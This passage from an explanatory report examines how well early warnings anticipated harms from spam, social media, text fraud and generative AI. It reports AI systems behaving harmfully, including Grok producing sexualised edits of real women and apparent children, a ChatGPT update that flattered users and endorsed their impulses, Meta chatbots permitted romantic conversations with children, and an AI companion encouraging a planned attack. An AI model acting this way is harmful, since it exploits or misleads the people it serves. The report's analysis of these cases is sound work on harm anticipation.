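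| Harm to teenagers | 2019: Instagram's body-image slide | Early 2010s: smartphones spread among teenagers | Disputed | None measured | None | Unknown |
| Smishing | February 2003: Taiwan's Consumers' Foundation | Before 2003: more mobile subscriptions than people in Taiwan | June 2004: national police campaign in China | March 2022: Singapore's register of sender names | None | 16 months |

Some of these dates are rough. Filters had eased the nuisance for email users by 2006, but spam's share of all email was still rising. Mass deployment in Myanmar probably came before 2018, since Type Investigations reports that most mobile phones there came with Facebook already installed. The smishing row uses Asian dates, but Americans' reported losses to text scams were still under $100 million in 2020, so the Taiwanese warning came about two decades early for them.

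Counting vaguer warnings would lengthen some lead times. Including Postel's 1975 memo on the inability to refuse messages would raise the lead time for spam from 22 years to 25. The lead time for extremist groups would go from zero to nearly 20 years, because Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson expected the internet to help scattered militias find each other. But they did not foresee software inviting people to join, which was the harm Lee measured. Mary Preston's 1941 article on children addicted to radio crime dramas shows only that adults worry about new media, so it should not count as 70 years' notice of the harm to teenagers.

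Stricter rules for what counts as a warning shorten the lead time. If only a forecast with a number counts, the first warning about spam is Jupiter's, from about 2000, which leaves no lead time instead of 22 years. If a warning about filter bubbles has to describe hidden software that ranks by predicted clicks, the first is Pariser's in 2011, which also leaves no lead time. People who disagree about whether there were decades of notice or none may just be using different rules.

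### Why precise warnings came late

The two warnings with the longest lead times came from people who reasoned from how a network worked, before most of the public had joined it. They did not predict when the harms would come or how large they would be. Warnings based on measurements mostly came at or after mass deployment, because there was little to measure before then. For example, Lee could trace group joins to Facebook's own tools only because Facebook had recorded how people joined.

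Myanmar is the main exception, because Benesch's fairly specific warning came before most people there used Facebook. Even so, she could draw on what was already known about the country's earlier violence and Facebook's size elsewhere. A company that expands country by country can learn from the early countries in time to protect the later ones, but Facebook does not seem to have tried. A person who worked on its Myanmar policy told Type Investigations that engineers had decided to add Burmese on the fly, as a "feel-good thing".

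Lack of time explains part of the inaction. The damage was already under way when Lee gave her presentation, and probably also when Instagram's researchers wrote their slide. But lack of time doesn't explain the inaction in Myanmar, where Facebook had three years, and it explains the inaction on spam even less. YouTube took about a year to change its recommendations after Chaslot's public criticism, which gives some idea of how fast a willing company can move.

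### Who paid for the harm

Companies are quicker to deal with a harm that costs them money. Junk mail forced email providers to buy far more servers, and within about three years of spam becoming the majority of email, filters were blocking most of it for many users. Phone operators, by contrast, earned up to 10 cents from each fraudulent text, and Singapore opened its register of sender names almost 18 years after the Chinese police campaign. Incentives may not explain the whole difference, because an email provider can filter its own users' mail without anyone else's cooperation, while a register needs every operator in the country to take part.

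*Why did business not react with precaution to early warnings?*, by Le Menestrel and Rode, reviews the cases in the European Environment Agency's two volumes on early warnings. In virtually all of them, somebody had warned of the harm, but the prospect of short-term profit gave companies a strong reason to carry on. The industries that did support precaution were mostly those that stood to lose from the harm. Oyster farmers at Arcachon in France supported restrictions on TBT, a poison in boat paint, and French beekeepers fought for recognition of the evidence against the insecticide Gaucho.

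The agency chose most of these cases because the warnings had proved right, so the cases cannot show how companies usually treat warnings. Le Menestrel and Rode add that blaming companies in hindsight often misses their managers' mixed motives. The oyster farmers and beekeepers are still useful evidence because they were also businesses and had no better forecasts than the chemical makers, but had a different interest.

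### When the fix threatened growth

Facebook's managers weakened or limited several fixes that might have reduced activity on the site, including the rule on hyperactive users. With live video, the warning came before launch. Zuckerberg introduced Facebook Live in April 2016, reportedly under pressure from Snapchat. Alex Stamos, then the chief security officer, heard about it only a couple of months before the launch. A source told Type Investigations that the policy and safety teams also learned of it late, recommended a delay and were ignored. Facebook denied that it had rushed and said it had considered how people might misuse the product.

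Two other sources described staff working around the clock after the launch to remove videos of suicides and rapes. Guy Rosen, a Facebook vice president, later acknowledged "a string of bad things" and said that people from several teams had dropped other work for two to three months to deal with them. A delay of similar length before launch might have prevented some of this, as Stamos believed. But the teams may have needed to see what people broadcast before they knew what to build.

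Stamos, who had run security at both Facebook and Yahoo, gave a more sympathetic reason for the lack of foresight: nobody had time for it. "There was never not a fire at either Facebook or Yahoo," he said. His team ranked possible harms by how common, likely and severe they were, and spent its limited staff time on the worst. Under that system, a harm that has not happened yet will usually rank below one that is happening now.

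Individual employees have similar incentives. Bliss and colleagues point out that companies reward people for writing code and delivering local benefits, but seldom for finding a problem that would stop a project. Managers can also overestimate the drawbacks of a fix, as Facebook's managers seem to have done with the angry reaction.

### The burden of proof

People outside a company usually have to prove harm before anyone acts, because lawsuits normally require proof of damage and legislators tend to wait for a visible problem. The company often holds the evidence. Andrews notes that social media companies constantly collect data and run experiments but rarely share the results. Lee's presentation on extremist groups stayed private for four years. In 2018 Twitter began a study on civility with Benesch and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell, then abandoned it, citing coding errors. A second attempt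 lasted a few days, and Benesch told Type Investigations that Twitter gave no explanation.

Lead in petrol is the closest parallel, and the delay was much longer. Collingridge thought that nobody in 1908 could have predicted the problems with lead. By 1925, when companies were beginning to sell leaded petrol widely in the United States, many experts at a public hearing predicted that it would harm health. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) reports that an alcohol additive worked equally well and that experts judged it cleaner. The American industry chose lead anyway and exported it to the rest of the world.

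For more than 40 years, according to Le Menestrel and Rode, only General Motors and the Ethyl Corporation, which had an interest in the additive, paid for the relevant studies. General Motors also controlled what the US Bureau of Mines could publish. Industry scientists called the lead levels in people's bodies normal, but in the 1960s and 1970s independent researchers showed that they were hundreds of times higher than before the industrial revolution. Countries began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s, about half a century after the hearing, and children's blood lead then fell quickly.

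A company that studies its own product risks having the findings used against it. Le Menestrel and Rode cite research suggesting that consumers reward honest disclosure of bad news only in very limited circumstances. Companies therefore have a reason to avoid such studies or keep the results private. Instagram's researchers studied their product, and Meta has been confronted with their slides ever since.

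Proof of harm can also go out of date. The European Environment Agency's *In conclusion* observes that a technology has often changed by the time anyone confirms that it did harm, so people assume that the new version is safe. Facebook defended itself this way when it replied to reports of Lee's findings. Its defence may have been true, but only the company's own data could show whether it was.

### Warnings of the wrong harm

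Some warnings came early but pointed people towards the wrong precautions. Sunstein proposed remedies for isolation, but hostility is the better-supported harm. Dwork and Naor designed their puzzles to deter advertisers rather than criminals who controlled a million hijacked computers.

In the late 1960s and 1970s, American companies lined water pipes with plastic made using the solvent PCE, and builders laid more than 700 miles of them in New England. Doctors had once used PCE to treat hookworm, so its side effects were already on record, as were its effects on some workers. In 1976 investigators found that it was leaching into the drinking water. The early evidence did not include cancer and birth defects from low doses, the dangers that worry people most today, but the European Environment Agency argues that it was still enough to justify caution.

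That argument works better for chemicals than for software. Asbestos is another example of what the agency calls "harm expansion." Scientists linked it to the lung disease asbestosis by 1929, to lung cancer in 1955 and to the cancer mesothelioma in 1960. A ban prompted by asbestosis would also have prevented the two cancers. With software, it is harder to reduce a user's exposure to a feed without removing the feed, and the remedies are more specific, so a warning that gets the harm slightly wrong can be useless.

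### Nobody with the power to act

A regulator can block a dangerous product without accurately forecasting its harms, as the United States did with the sedative thalidomide. A German company began selling the drug in 1957, and it caused severe malformations in thousands of children whose mothers had taken it during pregnancy. Animal tests had not revealed the danger. A chemist, a pharmacologist and a medical officer reviewed the American application. None was satisfied with the data, according to Andrews, and they held up approval until the applicant withdrew it. They did not have to predict birth defects, because the law let them keep the drug off the market until the applicant had shown it was safe.

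No agency had similar power over a news feed, or over email once ARPANET had closed. Telecoms regulators have more power over texts than over chat apps. Andrews observes that companies in sectors with strong network effects and little oversight run small trials only to check that the product works, then release it to everyone.

### Computer scientists who did not look

University researchers are a useful comparison because they face fewer commercial pressures. For *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists from 10 North American universities, half of them professors and half doctoral students or postdocs. Nine worked mainly on AI, and the others worked in fields including security, robotics and accessibility. All did applied work that had led, or could lead, to systems for the general public.

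All 20 researchers said that people in their field should consider the unintended consequences of their work, but none did so proactively. Ten said they did not spend enough time on it, and four said they spent none. They usually thought about consequences when they had to, such as for a grant application or a conference's ethics statement. Yet 18 of them had seen their own research have unintended consequences.

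Do and colleagues found two main barriers: the lack of any accepted method and pressure to publish quickly. Card decks and other brainstorming tools exist, but no participant reported using them. One researcher said that technical obstacles were the priority and that social consequences were never treated as obstacles.

Participants also had reasons to think that anticipating harms was someone else's job or unnecessary. Some relied on the university committees that approve research on human subjects, although American rules bar those committees from considering effects on society. Others thought that good intentions made harm unlikely, or that their prototypes were too obscure to matter. One team that expected little interest in its online demonstration received more than a million hostile test inputs from the public.

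The study provides less evidence about researchers who foresaw a harm and pressed on, because so few had looked for one. Most participants responded when consequences appeared. Thirteen described changing later research decisions, and three of those dropped a project or an idea. The main failure seems to have come earlier, when nobody set aside time to think about what might go wrong. This supports Bliss and colleagues' claim that some harms are "willfully unforeseen", although "willfully" is too strong for people who mostly had neither time nor a method.

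Twenty volunteers cannot represent a whole field, but their admissions are fairly credible because people seldom invent failings of their own. A bigger limitation is that the study cannot show whether looking for harms would have helped, because none of the participants had done so systematically.

### The case for waiting

Not all of this inaction was a mistake. Andrews, who wants people to anticipate harms better, concedes that reactive remedies rest on evidence, so society is less likely to waste money on trivial concerns. That matters if most warnings are false alarms, as in the British health study. Acting on every worry about email in 1978 would have meant addressing unfair competition and censorship as well as junk email.

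Sometimes the only option is to wait for evidence of harm. Manufacturers began producing CFCs, the gases used in refrigerators, on an industrial scale in the 1930s. The gases made it possible to transport food and medicine cold, and no chemist connected them with damage to the ozone layer until 1974. In 1987, governments agreed to phase them out. Nobody in 1930 could have justified giving up refrigeration to prevent a reaction that was still unknown.

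Early action does have the advantage of being much cheaper. Bliss and colleagues cite a 2002 American government report that found that correcting a software error after release costs 30 times as much as correcting it during design. If the same ratio held for social harms, a company that fixed every problem somebody warned of would save money as long as more than one warning in 30 (about 3.3%) proved right. Even the health study's 14% is well above that.

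The ratio probably does not carry over. It applies to errors with a known correction, and even a designer who was certain in 1982 that spam was coming would not have known which remedy would work. Gates still did not know in 2004. The calculation also leaves out the benefits people lose when a product is delayed, which would favour acting later, and the harm they suffer before a late fix, which would favour acting sooner.

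The European Environment Agency makes a different argument, that more false alarms are acceptable because a government can cancel an unnecessary precaution and lose only time and money, whereas ignoring a correct warning may cause permanent damage. Precautions can also do permanent harm, as when the swine flu vaccination programme of 1976 caused deaths. But reversibility still helps to sort the six cases. Spam was expensive but reversible, so people who waited until the 1990s to worry about it could reasonably defend themselves. The killings in Myanmar were irreversible, and the available precautions, such as hiring people who could read Burmese, took almost nothing away from users.

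### A product that Google held back

Google's decision on face recognition allows a rough test of the idea that restraint sacrifices too much. By 2011 the company had software that would have let someone photograph a stranger and search for them online. IT Pro's *Google keeping face recognition under wraps over privacy criticisms* reports that campaigners feared stalking and fraud. On 31 May 2011 Eric Schmidt, Google's executive chairman, told a conference, "We actually built that technology and we withheld it." As far as Schmidt knew, it was the only technology Google had built and then decided to stop.

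The commitment was less firm than it sounds. IT Pro describes a delay until Google had tested the technology more thoroughly. Newser's *Google* (2011) quotes Schmidt as saying earlier that month that Google was "unlikely" to build a database of faces. Picasa, Google's photo service, already suggested matches for faces in a user's own pictures. Consumer Watchdog's *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?* was skeptical of Schmidt's statements, but the campaign group was already a critic of Google's privacy record.

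Still, the warning came before any launch, and Google gave up whatever it might have earned from software it had already paid for. It could afford to do so because its search advertising did not depend on recognising faces. A start-up with only one product would have found the decision much harder. Nobody knows what the public lost by not having the tool, or how much stalking was prevented.

Schmidt also predicted, without giving a date, that "some company" was going to cross the line, and he was right. Clearview AI built a face search engine that police forces use. *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) describes a prototype that could extend a search to a person's online identity, background and associates. In June 2026 WIRED found face recognition code in the phone app for Meta's smart glasses. The app was on 50 million phones, and Meta removed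 the code a day later, according to *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026). *Meta Strips Facial Recognition Code From Smart Glasses App After Public Outcry* (Quintin and Alajaji, 2026) attributes the removal to public pressure.

Even when a warning is certainly right, a precaution by a single company may prevent little of the harm, because a competitor may release the same product the next year. That is a better argument against acting alone than any doubt about the forecast. It is weaker here than it looks, because a face search engine for police poses a different danger from one available to everyone, and Google's restraint helped to delay the public version. The harm was also unusually easy to foresee. Anyone who heard that the product could turn a photograph of a stranger into a name could work out how a stalker would use it.

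## Were the social harms of AI seen so far forecast?

Unlike the designers of email, AI developers could learn from spam, recommender systems and text fraud, and some tried to list the harms of AI in advance. Three of the best-known attempts came before November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT and made AI-written text widely available to the public. They can be scored the same way as the old warnings about email.

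### Three documents from before ChatGPT

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) considered deliberate attacks using technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. The report had 26 authors and built on a 2017 workshop in Oxford. Much of its reasoning was about the labour that attacks require. A generic phishing email costs almost nothing but rarely works, while a message tailored to one person works better but takes a skilled fraudster time to research and write. If software does the research and writing, a fraudster can send many tailored messages with little work.

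From this they developed scenarios that included imitated voices, chatbots that win a victim's trust over a long conversation, fake videos of state leaders and floods of noise that make real information hard to find. They also described a cleaning robot that carries a bomb to a finance minister. They wrote that the scenarios were "not intended to be definitive forecasts". Most of the scenarios reach step 3 of the four-step scale, because they identify the victims and the method but don't estimate how likely or how widespread the harm would be.

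The report did include one forecast with a number and a date. In a survey at Black Hat, a security conference, 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented case, but nobody could check this step 4 forecast because, as they pointed out, an investigator often can't tell whether software or a person wrote a phishing email.

A year later, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, a language model (software trained to predict the next word in a text). OpenAI named four malicious uses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake social media posts, and spam and phishing. It withheld the full model at first and released a much smaller one, followed by two larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. During those nine months, its staff watched online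 forums for signs of misuse, and outside researchers tested the larger versions.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported "minimal evidence of misuse" of GPT-2. People had discussed using it for spam and phishing, but no one seemed to have written code to do so. Oren Etzioni, who ran a rival laboratory that had also released a model in stages, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

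The announcement looks like a false alarm about GPT-2 itself, but it has held up much better as a warning about language models in general. OpenAI (2019) had said in August that the problems would grow over time. Getting convincing text out of GPT-2 reliably still took skill, but Solaiman and colleagues warned that an easy public interface could trigger these problems by letting unskilled people misuse such a model. They called this a substantial threat whose timing was hard to predict, and ChatGPT provided such an interface three years later.

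The staged release gained less time than it might seem, because students at Brown University published a similar model before OpenAI released the full one. Stability AI began a staged release of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in 2022. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that somebody leaked the model's weights, the numbers that define a trained model, after 12 days.

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), from the AI company DeepMind, was the most systematic of the three documents. It listed 21 risks and marked each one "observed" or "anticipated". The observed risks included stereotypes and false information, while disinformation, fraud, malicious code, surveillance and misplaced trust in human-like chatbots were still anticipated. The labels separate predictions from descriptions of harms that had already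 begun, which helps anyone scoring the list later. But "anticipated" meant only that somebody still had to work out how likely the risk was, so these warnings also stop at step 3.

Some of the list's best predictions are asides, as were Enck and colleagues' remarks on phishing. The section on fraud mentions in one sentence that people might pass off a model's text as their own, for example to cheat in an exam. That is probably now among the most common misuses of chatbots.

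### Sexual deepfakes, which the three documents largely missed

In late 2017 Reddit users began posting pornographic videos in which software had replaced the performers' faces with those of celebrities. They called the videos deepfakes, a word that now covers any realistic AI forgery of a person. Brundage and colleagues added a paragraph about them, but treated them as an early sign that people would no longer be able to trust video, and did not discuss the harm to the women shown. OpenAI was writing about a text model, and Weidinger and colleagues excluded systems that combine language with images. The harm with the most obvious victims therefore fell outside or at the edge of all three analyses.

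Other people had described the use of deepfakes for sexual exploitation. In July 2018 the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron circulated a paper, *Deep Fakes*, that covered it along with political uses. In October 2019 the security company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and found that 96% were nonconsensual pornography. People who worried mainly about fake speeches by politicians then had evidence that most makers of deepfakes were producing pornography instead.

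In 1996 the US Congress banned computer-made pictures that appeared to show child abuse, partly because it expected them to become indistinguishable from photographs. The Supreme Court struck down that ban in 2002 but left in place a separate ban on altering pictures of identifiable children. Congress had therefore foreseen both kinds of image, though not how many there would be, more than 20 years before the AI researchers wrote their lists.

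The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images and has them removed, began monitoring AI-generated versions in early 2023, according to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) reports that the charity found 8,029 realistic AI images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,440, and CBS News' *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs in 2025* (2026) adds that over half were in the most severe category.

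*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, and that 98% of those with a recorded age and gender showed girls. If all these counts use the same definitions, the number of still images found fell by about a third between 2024 and 2025 while videos multiplied, so the new rise starts from a low year. Even so, the IWF found nearly as many still images in six months of 2026 as in the whole of 2024. The counts include only what its analysts found, which is part of what exists.

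Some victims are reporting the images themselves. A British service that helps children remove nude pictures of themselves from the internet has received 420 reports of suspected fakes so far in 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026), citing the Guardian.

Developers had years to prepare for people using image generators to make sexual images. Stable Diffusion came with a filter against such images, but users could switch it off. In December 2023 researchers at Stanford University confirmed more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public collection of links to pictures that developers had used to train image generators. Around New Year 2026 users of Grok, the chatbot built into X, asked it to undress women in photographs, and it often did. The Center for Countering Digital Hate,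 a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. X first limited the feature to paying users and then said it would block such edits of real people.

Chesney and Citron's paper had appeared seven and a half years earlier. By 2026, anyone launching an image editor should have tested for this harm, and the test would have taken minutes.

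### Voice cloning and AI-written fraud

The 2018 warning about imitated voices came true quickly. In March 2019, 13 months later, the head of a British energy company transferred €220,000 after a phone call from a man he took to be his boss in Germany. The company's insurer told the *Wall Street Journal* that the caller had used voice-cloning software, though outsiders had no recording to check. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were fake. Six years earlier, Brundage and colleagues had said that chatbots might "perhaps eventually" pose as somebody in a video chat.

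They wrote mostly about attacks on organisations and public figures. By March 2023 the FTC was warning families about callers who used a cloned voice to pose as a grandchild in trouble. Weidinger and colleagues came closer to forecasting fraud against families. In their invented example, a fraudster poses as a relative in a message and suggests that everyone chip in for a birthday present. Weidinger and colleagues also reasoned that most fraudsters automated only the first message, so software that could keep a conversation going would save them the work of finding out who was gullible.

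An experiment supports the argument that AI removes the trade-off between cheap messages and tailored ones. Fredrik Heiding and colleagues (2024) sent phishing emails to 101 people. Of those who received generic messages, 12% clicked a link, compared with 54% each for messages written by human experts and messages that AI researched and wrote by itself. The sample was small and the experiment measured clicks rather than lost money, but the gap is large.

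The early writers were right about the method and the victims of AI fraud, but none of them said how much money people would lose. Americans' reported fraud losses reached a record in 2025, but AI's share of them is still unmeasured because victims often do not know whether a machine wrote the message or spoke on the phone.

Developers' precautions have varied widely. In March 2024 OpenAI said it would not yet widely release a tool that could copy a voice from 15 seconds of speech. A year later Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, examined six voice-cloning products and found that four had no meaningful way to stop a customer from copying someone's voice without consent. Other companies could sell what OpenAI held back, as they could when Google held back face search.

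### Election disinformation, which was exaggerated

Fake videos of politicians were among the harms predicted most clearly in 2018, and by 2024, when more than 60 countries held national elections, many people expected serious harm. In a World Economic Forum report that January, about 1,500 experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the top global risk for the next two years.

Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording circulated in which a party leader seemed to discuss rigging the vote. In January 2024, thousands of people in New Hampshire got a phone call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. American regulators fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million.

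But researchers who counted such fakes found few. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, identified 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes during the UK general election and 11 across the French and European elections combined, and found no sign that they changed a result. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes that WIRED magazine had collected worldwide. Half were not meant to deceive, such as a candidate's speech translated with AI. They judged that the makers of the other half could have produced similar material cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation its fact-checkers rated during the main elections of 2024.

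Each count is incomplete. Meta's includes only what fact-checkers examined, and no researcher can see what people forward in private chats. An effect on a close vote would also be hard to detect. But people had feared an effect too large to miss, so the prediction for 2024 counts as a false alarm.

Precautions might explain some of the gap. Twenty technology companies promised in February 2024 to combat deceptive election content, and OpenAI said ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the American candidates in the month before the vote. But people could make such pictures with freely available image generators that had no such rule. Kapoor and Narayanan argue, more convincingly, that people who want to believe a false story don't need a sophisticated forgery, so making forgeries easier to produce makes little difference. This fits the evidence on YouTube, where audience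 demand mattered more than the algorithm.

The warnings of 2018 and 2021 included some of the doubts. Weidinger and colleagues recorded that some researchers thought hiring people to write disinformation would stay cheaper than using AI, and Brundage and colleagues noted that propaganda does not require AI. They also correctly predicted something less dramatic, that good forgeries would make it easier for people to deny real evidence. In August 2024, for example, Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was AI-generated.

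The studies cover the tools available in 2024. Video generators have improved a great deal since, so the studies give less reason for confidence about later elections, except where they show that disinformation was never limited by a lack of convincing fakes.

### Delusions and dependence

In August 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard published an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* asking whether chatbots would cause delusions in people prone to psychosis. He reasoned that talking to a chatbot feels like talking to a person even though the user knows it isn't one, and that this contradiction might feed delusions. He made up examples of several kinds of delusion, including one in which a patient stays up all night with a chatbot, believes they have worked out how to save the planet from carbon emissions, and emails the idea to Al Gore.

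In spring 2025, about 20 months later, newspapers began reporting real cases. In one, Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, talked to ChatGPT for about 300 hours over three weeks, came to believe he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics, and wrote to security agencies to warn them. His case closely resembles the Al Gore example.

Østergaard's warning is on step 3. He gave no number, and his explanation was only partly right, because later cases pointed more to chatbots' habit of agreeing with users than to any contradiction in the users' minds. He described the editorial as guesswork in the title of his 2025 paper on the subject. His warning also came after the first instance. In December 2021 a psychotic man entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen, and in July 2023 a court heard that an AI companion had encouraged him.

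It is easy to read a forecast into an older quotation. In 1976 Joseph Weizenbaum, who had written the simple chatbot ELIZA ten years earlier, said that brief exposure to it could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He meant that users thought the program understood them, but readers who know about the cases of 2025 will take him to mean something closer to psychosis.

Dependence was easier to foresee than delusions. In Weidinger and colleagues' invented example, a lonely user asks for a therapist or a friend, and the chatbot claims to be a qualified therapist. They feared that people would trust such a system too much, and thought a model that is right 99% of the time might be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people would come to rely on the more accurate one. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) cites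 an estimate that 52% of American teenagers talk to AI companions at least a few times a month, and mentions suicides blamed partly on such relationships.

Knox and colleagues drew some of their potential harms from science fiction, which they think can identify risks long before academics discuss them. That may be true, but someone who picks the stories after the first lawsuits already knows which harms have been alleged. Knox and colleagues call their proposed links between AI companions' traits and harm speculative, and most of these links still need testing.

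The size of the problem is unsettled. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. But roughly 0.3% of people worldwide have schizophrenia, so some users would show such signs even if chatbots were harmless, and the estimate doesn't measure how many became ill because of ChatGPT. A four-week study of nearly 1,000 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that heavier users were lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. The study did not randomly assign how much people used it, so the loneliness may have come first, as with Instagram.

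Uncertainty about the harms does not excuse the developers' record. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. Some of its expert testers had said beforehand that the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it because users in a trial had liked it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and called the launch a mistake. Knox and colleagues also cite internal Meta rules that allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Published warnings were available to both companies, and OpenAI also had the concerns of its own testers.

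### Floods of machine-written text

Brundage and colleagues predicted "denial-of-information attacks", in which bots fill a channel with false or distracting material until people can't find anything real. Weidinger and colleagues expected language models to produce fake research papers that would be hard to detect. Two scientific publishers had already withdrawn 120 computer-generated papers in 2014.

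The first well-known flood of machine-written submissions came in February 2023, five years after the 2018 report, when the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* closed to new stories after receiving about 500 machine-written ones in a few weeks. On 1 October 2026 the preprint server arXiv, where scientists post papers before formal review, limited each submitter to two papers a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, which announced the cap, describes it as a stopgap. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years to 40,363, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

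Forecasters predicted the flood but were mostly wrong about who would cause it. The 2018 scenarios involved attackers trying to silence a channel, but the senders in 2026 are mostly authors who want another publication, and many of their papers may be honest. As with spam, the burden falls on moderators and readers rather than senders. Dwork and Naor's 1992 analysis of junk mail describes the problem better than the AI scenarios do.

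AI developers' main technical response was software to detect machine-written text, and it worked less well as the models improved. The best detector that Solaiman and colleagues tested recognised GPT-2's text with about 95% accuracy, but they expected detection to get harder. In January 2023 OpenAI released a detector for newer models that caught 26% of machine-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. If a journal received 1,000 papers and machines wrote 100 of them, the detector would flag 26 of those and 81 of the human-written ones, so about three out of four flags would be wrong. OpenAI withdrew the detector that July.

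A cap avoids the problem because it limits the number of papers, however they were written. In 2019, Solaiman and colleagues similarly advised platforms to monitor the behaviour of accounts as well as the text. But a cap only restrains prolific submitters, so it does little when many people submit one or two papers each. Times Higher Education (2026) reported that submissions rose again in October, to 42,152. At a limit of two each, those papers came from at least 21,076 people if nobody got an exemption.

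### How AI differs from email, feeds and texts

The table gives the dates for the harms above. The last column shows the time between the first explicit warning of each harm and the best available evidence of its scale.

| Harm | Warning | First known case | Evidence of scale | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes of adults | July 2018 | Late 2017 | January 2026: millions of Grok images | 7½ years |
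| AI images of child abuse | 1996 | By early 2023 | 2025: 8,029 found by the IWF | 29 years |
| Voice-cloning fraud | February 2018 | March 2019 | Not measured separately | Unknown |
| Election deepfakes | February 2018 | By September 2023 | Little found in 2024 | Not applicable |
| Delusions linked to chatbots | August 2023 | December 2021 | Spring 2025: press reports, cause unsettled | 20 months |
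| Floods of text | February 2018 | February 2023 | October 2026: arXiv's cap | 8½ years |

People adopted AI much faster than earlier technologies. It took 22 years from the first email advertisement for half of American adults to get online, while ChatGPT reached 800 million weekly users less than three years after its release. This speed makes forecasting harder because there is little time to learn from early users. Less than two years passed between Østergaard's warning and the reported cases, so a long clinical study testing his idea would still have been collecting data. Fast adoption does make harms easier to measure once they exist, since OpenAI can search hundreds of millions of conversations for signs of distress, which nobody could have done with the world's email in 1995.

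AI systems also keep changing, which makes it harder to predict the harms of a particular product. The protocol behind email stayed much the same for decades, so a weakness spotted in 1978 was still there in 1998. Solaiman and colleagues' reassuring findings of 2019 were sound for GPT-2 but out of date within a few years, and one update in April 2025 very quickly changed how ChatGPT treated its users. What AI will be able to do is easier to predict, because the direction of change is clear. Brundage and colleagues printed a row of computer-generated faces from 2014 to 2017 that went from crude to nearly photographic, and readers could extend the trend. Albright's judges likewise found forecasts about computing more accurate than those about other fields.

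The effect of AI being general-purpose is less obvious. A text message can carry only a limited range of frauds, while a language model can help with almost anything people do in words, so the list of possible harms is very long. Weidinger and colleagues listed 21 risks without considering images. A longer list usually means a lower base rate, and authors who have to limit their scope will leave gaps, as all three groups did with sexual images. But people largely use a general-purpose tool for things they already did. Fraud, junk mail and sexual abuse all existed before AI, and anyone could have asked the police, moderators and charities that dealt with them what would happen if the work became nearly free.

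The clearest forecasts of sexual deepfakes and delusions came from two law professors and a psychiatrist who specialised in those harms. The 2018 report had 26 authors from universities, think tanks, a digital rights group and technology companies, and none gave an affiliation with an organisation that supports victims of abuse.

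## Which methods for anticipating AI harms work?

Most AI developers have no special knowledge of abuse or mental illness, so researchers have built tools and exercises to help them think of what could go wrong. Other methods involve estimating the probability of a harm, or releasing a product slowly and watching for problems.

A good test of these methods would record the harms a method predicts before a product launches, then compare that list a few years later with the harms that had occurred. This would show what share of the actual harms the method predicted and what share of its predictions came true. Such tests are rare. Most studies count how many harms people can list with and without help, and ask other people whether the ideas sound plausible.

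### Looking for precedents

The easiest method is to look up what went wrong with similar products. In *Anticipating Unintended Consequences of Technology Using Insights from Creativity Support Tools*, Pang and Reinecke (2023) proposed collecting past incidents for this purpose. They were less sure about design fiction, which explores a technology through invented stories, because it can exaggerate and is hard to evaluate.

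A year later, Pang, Santy and colleagues (2024), in *BLIP*, described a tool that automates the collecting. They searched four technology magazines for articles on social media, voice assistants and virtual reality, and found 42,405. Software discarded those whose titles did not suggest a harm, and a language model checked the text of the rest, leaving 2,616. The model then summarised the harm in each article and assigned it to one of ten categories, such as health or politics. Users can browse the summaries and open the original articles. In a sample of 50 summaries, 42 were accurate.

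Nine computer scientists who worked on these subjects listed an average of 6.1 undesirable consequences from memory, then added 3.9 by searching online and another 7.0 by using BLIP. The comparison may understate BLIP's advantage because participants used it last, after they had run out of easier ideas. But the result mostly shows that people can list more harms when they have just read a catalogue of them.

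In a second study, closer to real use, six doctoral students searched BLIP for harms relevant to their own projects and bookmarked about eight articles each in 13 minutes. One was adding users' preferences to a model and had not thought this would have any consequences. After reading that too much personalisation might reduce creativity, the student thought the team should consider this risk. The study ended there, so it can't show whether any of the bookmarked harms later occurred.

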